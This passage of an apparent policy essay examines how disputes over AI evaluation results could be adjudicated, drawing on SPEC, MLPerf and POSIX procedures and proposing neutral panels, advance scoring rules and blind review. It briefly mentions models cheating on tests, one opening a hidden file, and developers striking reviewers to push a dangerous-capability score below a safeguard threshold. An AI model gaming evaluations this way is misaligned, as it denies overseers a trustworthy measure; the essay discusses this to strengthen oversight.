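SPEC can also act after publication. Tom's Hardware reports that SPEC attached a note to more than 2,600 published results, which effectively invalidated them. Intel's compiler, the program that translates code for the processor, had given one part of the benchmark an unfair boost. An industry-run organisation can evidently rule against a very large company. But SPEC's members elect its board and steering committee, so a company must take any appeal to people its competitors helped to choose.

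MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI systems, relies more directly on rivals to check each other. Each company that submits results must review at least one other company's work. The organisers rank the companies by number of results and pair them in that order, so nobody picks a reviewer. If discussion fails to settle an objection, the companies vote, even on their own results. MLPerf's rules call this a "balance of interests". If the vote is tied and no eligible chair will break the tie, a random number generator decides. For objections after publication, a committee can appoint an investigator who has no conflict of interest. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *MLPerf Inference v0.7 Results* (2020) records that MLPerf also introduced randomised third-party audits in 2020.

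An applicant for certification under POSIX, a standard for operating systems, can appeal against the ruling on a reported problem. According to The Open Group, the certification authority manages the appeal itself. In all of these procedures, the organisation behind the test or its members decide who hears the dispute. A decision about whether a model is safe to release needs someone more independent, though this arrangement may be good enough for disputes about computer speed.

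### Two sides who know the candidates

An evaluation dispute is usually between the developer and the evaluator, and both probably know the few specialists who could judge it. A panel might only have to decide whether 30 evaluation runs count as cheating, which takes technical skill but no knowledge of how companies fail.

These conditions suit shortlisting, with a coin toss to decide who goes first, because the party that offers the names can predict fairly well which one the other will choose. If the dispute needs three reviewers, a struck panel with two strikes per side is reasonable, since neither party has the advantage that a large developer would have over a freight company. Strike-and-rank is riskier between parties who know each other this well.

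The developer and the evaluator may both want a lenient panel, and the public has no strikes. The developer wants to release its model, and the evaluator wants to be invited to test the next one, so both might strike a reviewer likely to call the whole test worthless. Financial ties can add to the suspicion that their interests align. ARC Prize, for instance, accepts donations from AI labs, although it says they do not influence its testing.

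Rivals may not protect the public either. An MLPerf competitor gains when another company's result fails review. But when a test measures dangerous skills, developers have a reason to favor leniency toward a rival, because they can cite the ruling later. MLPerf's rule that decisions set no precedent would weaken this incentive, though developers would probably still remember a helpful decision.

A neutral body should therefore write the list of candidates. It could also fill one of the three seats by a random draw that caps each person's chance of being picked, and let neither party strike the member drawn. That member can't outvote the other two but can publish a dissent.

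### Choosing the panel before the result

Suppose a developer must add safeguards before releasing any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks in a 100-task test of hacking skill. Twenty of the tasks may be faulty. A panel of three will be chosen from seven candidates, of whom four would keep the doubtful tasks in the score and three would drop them. The table shows two possible results.

| | Result A | Result B |
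|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 80 sound tasks | 44 | 36 |
| Solved, of 20 doubtful tasks | 4 | 16 |
| Score with doubtful tasks | 48% | 52% |
| Score without them | 55% | 45% |

The developer needs a panel that keeps the doubtful tasks after result A, and one that drops them after result B. Suppose the evaluator also wants the release to go ahead, and the two take turns making two strikes each. After result A, they can remove all three people who would drop the tasks, and after result B, all four who would keep them. Either way, the panel finds that the model is below the threshold.

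If developers had to choose the panel before the test, they would not know which candidates to strike. If the test's two possible results are equally likely, any panel they chose would clear the model only half the time.

Timing makes no difference in this example if the parties want opposite outcomes and strike equally well. Each party strikes two of the people the other wants, which always leaves a panel of two members who would keep the tasks and one who would drop them. So choosing early mainly protects against the parties sharing an interest, or against one party being better at striking.

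It also works only when nobody can predict whether a ruling would raise or lower the score. Rulings on faulty tasks can do either, but counting cheating as failure can never raise it. A developer that wants a low score on a hacking test would know to favour reviewers who count cheating as failure, so someone neutral must also fix the scoring rule in advance. The tasks must stay secret too, or the developer can run the test privately and learn the likely result before striking any reviewers.

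MLPerf's rules call for final benchmark code and an agreed review timetable four weeks before companies submit results. Two-thirds of the submitters can vote to depart from the rules. This is useful if a timetable proves impossible, but it also lets companies reopen a question after they have seen the scores.

Fixing the conditions in advance also limits what Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. They applied the term to Astra's launch. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in the launch post after publishing it. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while an Anthropic model's maths score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores often shift in the last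 hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed when they revise a published figure. A panel needs at least that information, since it can't review a result that keeps changing.

The rules should also cover what happens if the test produces no reliable result, as with METR's time horizon for Sol. If the release can go ahead anyway, a developer benefits when its model cheats so often that nobody can score it. Requiring a new test first removes that benefit, but also gives the evaluator some power to delay a release.

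### Judging disputed items blind

Reviewers who don't know whose result they are judging have less opportunity to favour anyone. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a partial example of how this could work. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own judgement from the instructions, the tests and a reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They then labelled the fault, rated its severity and passed on disagreements for further review.

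For a disputed evaluation, an administrator could give the items to several reviewers separately, after removing the names of the model and developer and anything that shows how a ruling would affect the score. The administrator should also include items that nobody disputes, because reviewers who know that every item is under suspicion may expect to find faults. In OpenAI's audit, including some of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag would also have given some idea of how many faults it missed.

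The panel should then measure how often its reviewers agree. OpenAI reports that the engineers' fault categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, but this does not show how often the five engineers agreed with one another. Even a high figure can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 runs cheating, and they agree on 86 runs. Two people who labelled runs at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard statistic called kappa corrects for this:

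kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. With agreement this low, the definition of cheating is probably unclear, and the panel should publish the range of possible scores instead of one majority figure.

Disputes about faulty tasks are the easiest to review blind, because reviewers can often judge a task without seeing any model's answer. Blind review is hardest when reviewers have to establish what a model did, because the model's notes may reveal its identity. Astra, for example, wrote notes for itself in compact shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were unusually precise and dense, so a specialist who had read the published replays might recognise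 the style at once. The administrator could rewrite the notes in ordinary English, but this might remove evidence, such as the exact command a model used to open a hidden file.

The panel can test whether the blinding worked by asking each reviewer to guess the model. If there are five equally likely models and reviewers name the right one 60% of the time, rather than the 20% expected by chance, they are recognising it. Their rulings may still be correct, but a reviewer who favours or distrusts the model's developer could have ruled on that basis, so who chose the reviewers matters again.
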